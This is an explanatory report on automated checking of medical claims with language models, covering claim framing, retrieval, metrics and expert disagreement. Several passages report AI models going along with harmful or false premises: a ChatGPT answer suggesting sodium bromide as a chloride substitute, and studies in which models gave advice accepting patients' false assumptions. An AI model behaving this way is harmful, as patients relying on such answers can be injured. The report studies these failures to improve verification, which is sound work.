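# Using language models to verify medical claims: reliability, risks and requirements

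## What it means to check a medical claim, and what a wrong verdict can cost

Verifying a medical claim means finding the relevant research and deciding whether it supports the claim. Doctors, journalists and regulators have long done this by hand. Newer systems give some or all of the work to large language models, which learn to produce language from vast amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A verifier is a system that takes a claim and returns a verdict, usually with evidence and an explanation.

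The main argument for automating the checking of medical claims is the amount of reading it takes. *Preventive strategies for recurrent urinary tract infections in premenopausal women* (Clausen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and found 6,170 records on one question about one common infection. *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* (Sochowska, Buczkowska and colleagues, 2026) started from 6,231 records on much the same topic and kept 28. Expert checking is also slow. A company that wanted to advertise a cranberry powder in the European Union with a single health claim ran its literature search in January 2024. The European Food Safety Authority's expert panel published its opinion on the claim in April 2025, in *Pacran®, a powder obtained from cranberries, and defence against bacterial pathogens* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2025).

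Medical claims take almost no effort to produce. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration in which language models produced 102 misleading blog posts, with made-up references, in 65 minutes. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that public health agencies, which used to vet a small set of advisories before release, cannot vet the millions of personalised variants that AI systems might produce.

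### One claim, step by step

The claim that cranberry prevents urinary tract infections is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify who takes the cranberry, in what form, compared with what, or how success is measured. Clinical researchers specify these details using a scheme called PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome). One reasonable version of the question is whether, in women with repeated infections (population), cranberry products (intervention) reduce symptomatic infections confirmed by urine culture (outcome) compared with placebo or no treatment (comparator).

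Small changes in wording matter a great deal when checking a medical claim. If a claim about cranberry says "treats" instead of "prevents", there is no trial evidence to check it against. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, searched up to August 2023 for trials of cranberry as a treatment and found none that qualified.

The next step is retrieval, which means searching a collection such as PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. A language model can answer from its training alone, but that training stops at some date, and the model may produce fluent statements that are false. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches first, then gives the model the claim and the retrieved passages, and the model bases its answer on those passages. The instructions in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) are typical. They require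 the model to judge only by the passages supplied and to cite or quote the text that determined its verdict.

To check a claim that something works, a verifier should look for randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. The verifier then has to judge each trial, which can be difficult, as research on cranberry and urinary tract infections shows. Maki, Kaspar and colleagues, in *Consumption of a cranberry juice beverage...* (2016), gave 185 women a daily cranberry drink and 188 women a placebo for 24 weeks. Doctors diagnosed 39 infections in the cranberry group and 67 in the placebo group, but the time to an infection with a positive culture hardly differed between the groups (a hazard ratio of 0.97, where 1 means no difference). The trial therefore supports the claim if the outcome is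 a doctor's diagnosis, but not if it is a positive culture. Two of the paper's authors worked for Ocean Spray, which sells cranberry juice.

An earlier trial weakly suggests the opposite. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that 319 women drank cranberry juice or a placebo juice twice a day for six months. Infections came back in 19.3% of the juice group and 14.6% of the placebo group. If the juice had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

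Judging a trial can also depend on details that an abstract leaves out. In one trial of the powder that the European panel assessed, the published analysis dropped six women, all from the cranberry group. With all 182 women counted, the risk ratio (the risk with cranberry divided by the risk without it) was 0.50. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.25 to 1.02. That range just includes 1, which means no effect, so the result was not statistically significant. Leaving out only the three participants under 18, all in the same arm, gave a statistically significant ratio of 0.43, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.95.

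Weighing the trials together is the job of a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a stated method. *Cranberries for preventing urinary tract infections* (2023), another Cochrane review, covers 50 trials with 8,857 participants. The reviewers could pool 26 of them for infections with symptoms and a positive culture, and got a risk ratio of 0.70, or 30% fewer people infected. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. That rating comes from GRADE, a system that grades confidence in an estimated effect from high to very low. The average hides large differences between groups:

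| Population | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women with recurrent infections | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Children | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| People at risk after a medical intervention | 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Elderly people in institutions | 0.93 | 0.67 to 1.30 |
| Pregnant women | 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.50 |

The review's list of trial registrations includes the 2016 juice trial, so a verifier that retrieves both the review and the trial paper does not have two independent pieces of evidence. Language models tend to give too much weight to repeated reports of the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem.

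The last step is to give a verdict with citations. Most datasets and systems allow three verdicts, usually called supported, refuted and not enough information, though the names vary. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), the model chooses between "supported", "contradicted" and "unaddressed", and uses "unaddressed" both when the evidence is insufficient and when it does not address the claim. For women with recurrent infections, the verdict on cranberry should be "supported", citing the 2023 review and its moderate certainty. The verdict for elderly people in institutions is less clear. The reviewers write that there may be little or no benefit, which suggests "refuted", but the interval runs from a third fewer infections to 30% more, which suggests "not enough information". Some designers add a fourth label for difficult cases. The verifier in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended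 Evaluation Fail?* may answer "ambiguous" when some passages support a claim and others contradict it.

Narrowing the intervention also changes the verdict. Turck and colleagues set aside the Cochrane review because they could not tell whether the products in most of its trials matched the powder in the application. That left two trials, only one of which consistently showed a benefit, and they found the evidence insufficient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets juice makers claim a benefit for healthy women who have had an infection, but only with wording such as "limited and inconsistent scientific evidence". These bodies answered different questions from Cochrane or applied a different standard of evidence, so their conclusions do not really contradict its review.

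### How errors build up along the chain

Each step depends on the one before it. Suppose a verifier states the claim correctly 95% of the time, retrieves the right studies 85% of the time and judges them correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed in about 73% of cases (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90). At least one step fails for more than a quarter of claims, although no single step fails more than 15% of the time. With five independent steps at 90% each, all five succeed in about 59% of cases.

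Independence is a strong assumption, however, because the steps tend to fail on the same claims. A vague claim about a rare disease, for example, is hard to state, search for and judge. When a single model does every step, one misreading can also affect all of them. If the errors overlap as much as possible, all three steps succeed in 85% of cases, the rate of the weakest step. That falls to 70% if the errors never overlap, because the failure rates then add up to 30% (5 + 15 + 10). Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate between these two figures, and only a test of the whole chain can show the actual rate.

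A verifier can also make errors and still reach the correct verdict. Its search may miss one small trial that would not have changed the verdict, or its errors may cancel out. For example, it may misread "women with recurrent infections" as "pregnant women", retrieve studies that found no benefit, misread those as positive, and arrive at "supported", which happens to be correct. If the verifier above reached the correct verdict in a third of the cases where it made an error, it would score 82% on final verdicts, not 73%. About nine verdicts in every hundred would then be right for the wrong reasons, and their citations would not support them.

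### Measuring how often a verifier is right

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, conceals which mistakes a verifier makes. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and flags the ones it takes to be false:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false claims | 80 | 20 |
| 900 true claims | 90 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves alone, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Some researchers count true claims as the positives, which swaps the two figures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and computer scientists usually report it alongside precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.59.

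Each of the three verdicts has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the three. A verifier can't get a high macro-F1 just by always giving the most common verdict. In a set of 80 supported claims, 10 refuted and 10 with not enough information, a verifier that always answers "supported" is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for "supported" and zero for the other two verdicts, so its macro-F1 is only 0.30.

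Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what luck would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85 of 100 claims. If each calls half the claims supported and half refuted, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Sun and colleagues found the same kappa between GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a human reviewer when each separately chose papers for the team's review. If each rater instead calls 90 of the 100 claims supported, the agreement expected by chance rises to 82, and the same 85 agreements give a kappa of only 0.17. Human experts also disagree about what a claim means and what the evidence shows, so a verifier's score against their labels partly reflects those disagreements.

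### Harms of different kinds

None of these measures accounts for the harm a mistake can do. People may be injured if they act on a dangerous claim that a verifier has supported. The harm is harder to see when the verifier refutes a sound claim and, for example, a woman with repeated infections gives up something that might have spared her another course of antibiotics. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Nan (2026) writes that in automated detection, a single missed falsehood can let harmful advice spread, while false alarms can suppress legitimate information and erode trust.

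A verdict does a different kind of harm when it presents an open question as settled, as the changing advice on cranberry shows. In 2008 Guirguis-Blake, in *Cranberry Products for Treatment of Urinary Tract Infection*, told family doctors that cranberry products reduce infections, especially in women who get them repeatedly. After the 2012 update of the Cochrane review, its lead author, Ruth Jepson, told Infection Control Today that the team could not "see a particular need for more studies" of the juice, though studies of tablets might be justified. *Are Cranberry Products Effective for the Prevention of Urinary Tract Infections?*, a summary for family doctors, advised them to tell patients that the evidence did not show sufficient benefit. The 2016 juice trial enrolled its first participant in February 2013, and by 2023 the reviewers had 26 more studies and a favourable result. Each answer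 was a fair reading of the trials at the time. A verifier that returned a flat "refuted" in 2012 would have matched the best available review but misled people about how firm the answer was.

The harm from a wrong verdict also depends on who receives it. A patient often acts alone on a single answer. DeVerna and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of US adults reported, by March 2026, using AI for health information or advice. Of those users, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and few people in a hurry will open the citations. A clinician has the training to doubt a verdict and can read the study behind it. Any advice the clinician then gives is recorded in the patient's chart, where someone may later find the mistake. But a clinician who accepts a wrong verdict passes it on with a doctor's authority.

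Guideline writers have more time and more colleagues to catch an error, but one that gets through reaches everyone the guideline covers. Sochowska and colleagues estimate that 11.3 million US women have a urinary infection each year. A one-word verdict is also of little use to guideline writers, who need a verifier to report the effect, the population and the certainty. The European urologists' guideline, for example, gives cranberry a weak recommendation because the trials conflict, whereas the WikiGuidelines Group, an international panel, clearly recommends products with a standard dose of the presumed active ingredient.

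Suppose a platform uses the verifier from the table above, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to moderate posts, and one post in a hundred is false. Out of every 1,000 posts, the verifier flags 8 false ones and 99 true ones. If the platform removes every flagged post, it takes down about twelve true posts for each false one. A patient checking a single doubtful remedy might reasonably accept 90% specificity, but it is far too low for moderating posts at the scale of a platform.

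### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. Blood tests falsely showed far too much chloride, because a common laboratory method registers bromide as chloride. Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He stayed in hospital for three weeks and was stable two weeks after he left.

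The man in this case poisoned himself after consulting a chatbot, and the chatbot plausibly contributed. What ChatGPT wrote is unknown, because the doctors never saw the conversation and inferred only from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account believable, though he may have asked a different question. According to the doctors, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

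Later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. DeVerna and colleagues write that the man was following the chatbot's advice, and Al-Sibai writes in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself* that ChatGPT suggested the swap. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, harm from a chatbot's answer usually leaves no record outside the company that runs the chatbot, so nobody knows how many similar cases there are, or how many people the same chatbots have dissuaded from doing something harmful.

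The case also shows why a verifier needs to state the full claim before checking it. "Bromide can replace chloride" is true of some chemical uses, and a verifier that checked the sentence against a chemistry text could correctly return "supported". Once the claim specifies the population and intervention (a healthy man eating bromide daily for months), it is false and dangerous.

Al-Sibai reports that journalists at 404 Media repeated the doctors' experiment in 2025. ChatGPT again suggested sodium bromide, and it asked for more context but did not warn against the bromide. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, under which its products are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. The answers have since improved. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots,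 and none repeated the bromide mistake. This was one writer's informal test, so it cannot show how often chatbots might still make the mistake. Illingworth did fault the answers for what they left out. A verifier that checks an answer sentence by sentence would miss such omissions, because a missing warning leaves no claim to check.

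## Turning what people say into a claim that can be checked

The cranberry claim became checkable once it named a population, a comparator and an outcome. Most health claims are harder to check in their original form, as part of a forum post, a chatbot's answer or a worried question. Software usually prepares them in three steps. Claim detection picks out the sentences that assert something checkable. Rewriting (decontextualisation) makes a sentence understandable on its own, for example by replacing "it" with the name of a drug. Splitting (decomposition) divides a sentence that makes several assertions into separate claims. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) have a language model follow these steps in order and allow it to stop early with "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized".

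### What the preparation can lose

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "If your kidneys are healthy, a low dose of ibuprofen for a few days should ease the pain as well as codeine would." Careless splitting could reduce this to the claim "ibuprofen eases pain", which a verifier would be right to support. But that claim omits the condition about healthy kidneys, the dose, the duration and the comparison with codeine, and a reader with kidney disease could be harmed by relying on it. Splitting also can't recover the doctor's unstated assumption that the pain has no dangerous cause.

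Detecting and rewriting claims can also lose information. People on forums often put a claim as a question ("Anyone with sinus issues drinking pineapple juice?"), so a detector that looks only for assertions will miss it. Rewriting involves guesswork. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Ice is good for this situation". A model could reasonably turn that into "ice is good for a sprained ankle" and leave out the poor circulation that the patient mentioned earlier.

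Huang and colleagues compared three ways of splitting 300 answers to patients' questions into claims. A language model had written the answers by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. FActScore is a general method that its developers tested on biographies, VeriScore is designed to keep only verifiable claims, and MedScore is the team's own method for medical text. Two annotators judged every claim that the methods extracted from three of the answers, and called a claim incomplete if losing a condition or qualifier had changed its meaning. The last column gives the share of an answer's claims that GPT-4o judged true from its own knowledge, averaged over the answers from which the method extracted at least one claim.

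| Method | Claims from three answers | Valid | Incomplete | Judged true, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 17 | 32% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 4 | 70% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 0 | 82% |

Three answers are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. The last column is based on far more text, and the same answers look mostly false or mostly true there depending on which method split them into claims. VeriScore avoided incomplete claims partly by extracting very little. It found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 answers, though nearly all of them must have contained some medical information.

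Splitting may have become less of a problem since then. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in the splitting of 11 of the 120 passages inspected (9%). Most of the faults were minor, such as a slight change in meaning, and none involved an omission. Correcting the faulty splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average.

Splitting a claim into parts can make the final verdict worse, even when the split is clean. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, judge the rumours. Splitting helped only when human annotators had matched each part with its own passage of evidence. When the model got the same block of evidence for every part, its verdicts did not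 improve and often got worse, and the same was true of a set of COVID-19 claims. Wrong labels on the parts also carried over into the verdict on the whole claim, though a cautious "unverified" on one part did less damage than a confident mistake.

### Five experts and twenty Reddit claims

All of this assumes that a well-prepared claim has a verdict that experts would agree on. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, tested that assumption by giving medical experts the job that developers want to automate. (The paper came out in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.)

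The claims came from RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 posts from Reddit forums on 24 health conditions. For each claim, software extracted the population, intervention and outcome, and used them to retrieve ten abstracts from a database of about 800,000 randomised trials. Five clinical experts read the post and the abstracts. They rated how well each abstract matched the claim and whether each relevant abstract supported or refuted it. Then they chose one of six overall verdicts, which ranged from "Supports" to "Refutes" and included "Inconclusive" and "No Relevant Abstracts". They explained their choice in a paragraph and could give a separate verdict based on their own clinical knowledge. Each claim took them about 20 minutes.

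The experts worked through ten claims in the first round and five in each of the next two, and met to discuss their disagreements. Agreement stayed low after the second round, so the team changed the set-up for the third. A language model removed claims that no trial could ethically test, the experts got an explicit population, intervention and outcome for each claim, and the search improved. Even so, 20 of the 25 verdicts in the final round were "No Relevant Abstracts", and for three of the five claims all the experts chose it. Their agreement in that round was as follows:

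| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract's intervention match the claim's? | 0.714 |
| Does its population match? | 0.416 |
| Does its outcome match? | 0.200 |
| Is the abstract relevant overall? | 0.155 |
| Does the abstract support the claim? | 0.170 |
| Overall verdict from the ten abstracts | 0.124 |
| Verdict from the expert's own knowledge | −0.184 |

The experts could tell whether a trial had tested the right treatment, but they agreed much less on whether it had measured the right result. They gave the same overall verdict more often than the kappa of 0.124 might suggest. Five experts form ten pairs per claim, or 50 pairs over five claims, and the counts above imply that at least 34 of those pairs (68%) gave the same verdict. Kappa is low because most verdicts were the same, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The experts mostly agreed that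 they had no relevant evidence to judge by. Only five verdicts in the round were of any other kind, which is far too few to measure how well experts agree when they have relevant trials.

A claim from the second round is better evidence of real disagreement. A person with lupus wrote that a rheumatologist wanted them back on prednisone, a steroid, to reduce inflammation in the kidneys. One expert concluded from ten abstracts that the trials supported the claim. From the same abstracts, another concluded that they partially supported it and a third that they partially refuted it. A fourth found no relevant trials, because both groups received steroids and the trials tested the effect of adding a second drug. On that reading, none of them compared prednisone with no prednisone. The verdict depended on the comparator, which Joseph and colleagues had left out of every claim because people rarely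 state one.

### Vague claims, untestable claims and doubtful premises

The pineapple juice question came from someone on a cystic fibrosis forum who had read that the juice helps with sinus inflammation. The experts wanted to know how quickly it was supposed to work, and one objected that less inflammation should not be the only measure of success. The claim is vague, but the person who made it could clarify it by answering a question or two. Experts can still disagree about how to label a precise claim. If "helps" means within a few days, Joseph and colleagues consider the claim technically false. One expert might call that a small exaggeration, since the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a harmful promise of a quick fix.

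The grapefruit example has a different problem. Someone with epilepsy believed that grapefruit might change how two seizure drugs, oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam, work. That is fairly specific, but according to Joseph and colleagues no trial has examined it and such a trial may not be feasible. They list four reasons why trials can't settle a claim: it contains no intervention, the intervention would be unethical to test, the trial would be impractical, or the result would be of too little use for anyone to run it. The right verdict in such cases is "not enough information", since a missing trial does not count against a claim. Nor does it make the question unanswerable. Researchers could measure levels of the drugs in volunteers' blood after they eat grapefruit, and case reports might help too. (The grapefruit post is not among the 20 claims that the experts judged, so it illustrates the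 problem without adding to the count.)

The ADHD post is the hardest of the three. The writer takes methylphenidate, a stimulant, and says it "kind of stops working" in the last ten days of the menstrual cycle. A doctor suggested contraceptive pills, but the writer would rather not take more medication and mentions herbs that are "proven" to regulate the cycle. The claim extracted from the post was that herbs regulate the menstrual cycle in people with ADHD. "Regulate" is vague, and the experts read it in different ways, from easing symptoms to skipping periods. They also considered the post's premise, that the cycle affects the medication, incorrect, and they disagreed about whether a false premise should count against the claim. Rewriting the claim to define "regulate" would not have helped, because a verifier that returned "supported" would still have endorsed the premise without examining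 it, and the writer would still not know how to make the medication work.

But the premise may well be true. *Menstrual health and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) symptoms* (Kennedy, Baran-Goldwax and Lippé, 2026) covers 20 studies on the wider subject. In one of them, several people with ADHD said that their medication felt less effective in the second half of the cycle. *Female-specific pharmacotherapy in ADHD* (de Jong, Wynchank and colleagues, 2023) describes raising the dose of stimulants before menstruation. All nine women reported improvement, according to *ADHD and Sex Hormones in Females*, a systematic review. These studies are small and rely on what patients noticed, and some other research suggests the opposite, so "not enough information" would be a fair verdict on the premise. "Incorrect" is too strong, and a verifier built to copy these experts would have corrected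 a patient who may have been right.

Language models more often make the opposite mistake and go along with a false premise. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors had answered by correcting an assumption. In one example, altered for privacy, a 67-year-old who takes insulin and has a red, injured toe asks how best to pull out a splinter. The safe answer is to have the foot examined urgently. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) addressed a false assumption 88% of the time but still gave advice that accepted it 73% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the figures were 78% and 60%. When Claude was given a list of the false assumptions, it still gave advice that accepted them 33% of the time, so spotting a false assumption is easier than keeping it out of the advice.

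Sambara and colleagues did not measure how often the models correct premises that are true. The danger, summed up in the title of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), is that weak checking of premises makes answers to ordinary questions worse. A premise therefore needs its own search and verdict, like any other claim.

### Asking questions before giving a verdict

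Joseph and colleagues conclude that a checker should hold a conversation with the person instead of issuing one label. It would ask what the person means and why they want to know, and search for evidence as it goes. If it found no evidence, it would steer the person towards a related question that research can answer, and abstain if that failed. It would also describe the range of expert opinion in words, because the experts in the study often accepted each other's explanations even when their labels differed.

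The study supports only part of this. With twenty claims, five of them in the final round, it can show that these problems occur but not how common they are. The restriction to trials also contributed heavily to the 20 "No Relevant Abstracts" verdicts. Three of the final five claims were about suspected side effects, such as dandruff from a cystic fibrosis drug, and much of the evidence on side effects comes from observational studies and case reports. The experts couldn't search for themselves, so some of those verdicts may reflect a failed search. In the team's own trial run on five claims, the retrieved abstracts averaged between 1.5 and 1.7 for overall relevance, on a scale where 1 means irrelevant and 2 somewhat relevant. A wider and better search might have replaced many of these verdicts with more useful ones, but it would not have clarified what "regulate" meant, which is the stronger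 argument for asking for clarification. Joseph and colleagues did not build their conversational checker, so they have no results for it.

Others have tested parts of the idea. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, give the example "What should I take for a headache?". The wording is perfectly clear, but the answer changes if the person is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or has liver disease, and no database can supply that. The team hid such details from 487 questions about whether a food was safe to eat. In one condition a program asked for the missing detail and a simulated patient supplied it. In another, the model merely rephrased the question before answering. Of the 186 unsafe foods, the models wrongly passed as safe:

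| Model | Answered directly | Rephrased first | Asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 65 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 70 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 30 | 26 |

Rephrasing made all three models miss more unsafe foods, which suggests that rewriting a claim can do harm when the important fact is missing. Asking for the missing fact helped two of the models. Gemini missed more unsafe foods after asking, although it also raised fewer false alarms and its overall accuracy rose slightly. GPT-5.5 got 88% of the answers right without knowing the patient's condition, so the food alone must often have been enough to find the answer, which makes the test understate the value of asking. In a separate test on 1,034 invented patients with about half their symptoms hidden, asking raised GPT-5.5's rate of naming the exact diagnosis from 1.6% to 62.1%, but its rate of naming the broad type of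 illness rose only from 80.9% to 89.0%. The simulated patients answered from a complete record, whereas real patients forget things or misunderstand the question.

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, followed one realistic case from the first question to the final check. A 23-year-old woman writes that she may be pregnant and takes "acne capsules". A patient who had been treated for acne helped to write the scenario. The researchers asked two models what further information they needed. GPT-4o, run in September 2024, covered seven topics and asked for details of the acne medication. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model run in January 2025, covered six and did not ask about the medication. The woman then added that the drug was isotretinoin, which makes her question more urgent because it can seriously harm a developing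 baby.

Both models and three pharmacists, one of them an author of the paper, then checked GPT-4o's answer to the improved question. The pharmacists identified 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. Each model identified 13 claims and rated them all true. Ryan and colleagues report 86% agreement for both models, though 13 out of 16 would be 81%. The pharmacists took 18 minutes on average, GPT-4o took 42 seconds, and OpenBioLLM-70B took 33 minutes on hardware not set up for speed.

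The errors the models missed matter more than the percentage. Early in its answer, GPT-4o advised stopping isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it advised stopping at once. The pharmacists said the patient should stop immediately, without waiting for a test. A separate prompt to find contradictions did not turn up this one. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy. Checking claims one by one can easily miss both faults, because one is a conflict between two statements and the other is a matter of emphasis.

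The same models did better on 20 ready-made statements, half of them false, such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness." GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19. These statements already name the drug and the use, so the models didn't have to do the harder work of forming a claim that could be checked. With only 20 statements, a model that gets one claim in seven wrong would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. A single acne scenario, tested on models from 2024, also can't show how often a model would ask the right question about other drugs or illnesses. Newer models may ask better questions when prompted, but patients seldom think to prompt them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

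Asking also takes time, and Joseph and colleagues accept that checking will be slower and smaller in scale as a result. That is reasonable for a patient with a single worry, but it works badly for a platform checking thousands of posts, where the author may never reply and each reader has a different medical history. Joseph and colleagues also discuss working out the possible answers in advance and checking every version of the claim, but the number of versions grows quickly. If the herb claim has three plausible meanings of "regulate", three kinds of herb and three time frames, it becomes 27 claims, which would take nine hours to check at the 20 minutes the experts needed for each. A model would be much faster, but it would still need evidence for each version, and readers would have to work out which one applied to them.

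## Finding the studies that bear on a claim

Even a clear claim will get a poor verdict if the search misses the right studies. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, gave 100 claims to two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The claims came from SciFact, a dataset of claims that experts wrote from sentences in research papers. When the models were given the abstracts that settle each claim, their verdicts were right 86% and 79% of the time. When they had to search PubMed themselves, both were right 62% of the time.

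### From a claim to a few passages

The first step is to write a query, and a whole sentence makes a poor one because PubMed matches keywords and normally returns only papers that contain all of them. Saqlain submitted each claim almost word for word. SciFact's annotators had used papers for 64 of the claims, but the search found any of those papers for only 4 of them. When the models wrote their own queries, it did so for 12 or 13. Their queries were short, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and corrected spelling mistakes that would have made a literal search fail. A good query also joins synonyms with OR and separate ideas with AND. A query for the cranberry claim might be (cranberry OR Vaccinium) AND ("urinary tract infection" OR cystitis).

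A search often finds more papers than a model can usefully read, so the next step is to rank them. The standard keyword method is BM25, one of two that Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, use to search PubMed abstracts. Each word in the query adds this amount to a document's score:

IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here f is how often the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k sets how much repetition matters, and b sets how much length matters. IDF measures how rare the word is, as the logarithm of (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5), where n of the N documents contain the word. Suppose an index holds 20 million abstracts, of which 2,000 mention "cranberry" and a million mention "women". The IDFs are about 9.2 and 2.9, so a match on "cranberry" counts about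 three times as much. Each repetition adds less than the one before. With k at 0.9, an abstract of average length that mentions cranberry ten times gets only 1.7 times the credit of one that mentions it once.

Keyword search misses papers that use different words for the same thing. Embedding search, also called semantic or dense search, can find many of these papers. It uses a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks documents by how closely their lists match the claim's, usually by treating the lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them.

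Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, ran BM25 and embedding search on 20.6 million PubMed abstracts. Embedding search usually led to more of the true claims being judged as supported, but it could return papers on a related topic instead of the one in the claim. For a question about whether capsaicin patches help with neck pain, it returned trials of capsaicin for a different kind of pain, while BM25 found a trial on neck pain that showed no benefit. For a claim about the protein TMEM27, embedding search returned a paper about TMEM2.

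BM25 also did better on a claim that a mixture of rosemary, lovage and centaury relieves cystitis. It found a study of that exact mixture, and the system correctly returned "supported". But the study was in rats, so it was weak support for a claim about patients.

Many systems combine the two methods. In reciprocal rank fusion, a document at rank r in a list scores 1/(60 + r), and the system adds its scores from both lists. A paper that is third on both lists (0.0317) therefore ranks above one that is first on one and tenth on the other (0.0307). The gain from combining can be small. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested how well each method finds the key sentences within the right abstract. A weighted mix of both scores put at least one key sentence in the top five for 94.0% of 166 claims, which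 is one claim more than embeddings alone (93.4%) and two more than BM25 alone (92.8%).

Next, a second model reranks the shortlisted abstracts by scoring each one against the claim, which would be too slow to do for millions of documents. The system then chooses which passages to pass on. Barone and colleagues cut 20 results to at most three pieces of evidence because they had found in early experiments that three were usually enough.

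Giving a model more text also gives it more irrelevant material. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 medical questions. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and the 16 passages for a question together covered, on average, a third of the points a good answer needed. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Its answers were up to 6% less factual with retrieval than without.

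### What each source contains and what it hides

Vladika and Matthes also compared PubMed with Wikipedia and with the snippets that Google shows under each search result. DeBERTa, a small language model, produced the verdicts. The table covers HealthFC, a set of everyday health questions that medical experts had checked, and leaves out questions whose answer was "not enough information". The PubMed and Wikipedia rows use embedding search. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, so they may be off by a claim or so.

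| Evidence from | F1 for "supported" | True claims supported (of 202) | False claims refuted (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 0.720 | 171 | 23 |
| Wikipedia | 0.765 | 187 | 25 |
| Google snippets | 0.745 | 187 | 12 |
| Reference evidence | 0.819 | 168 | 84 |
| None (always answering "supported") | 0.764 | 202 | 0 |

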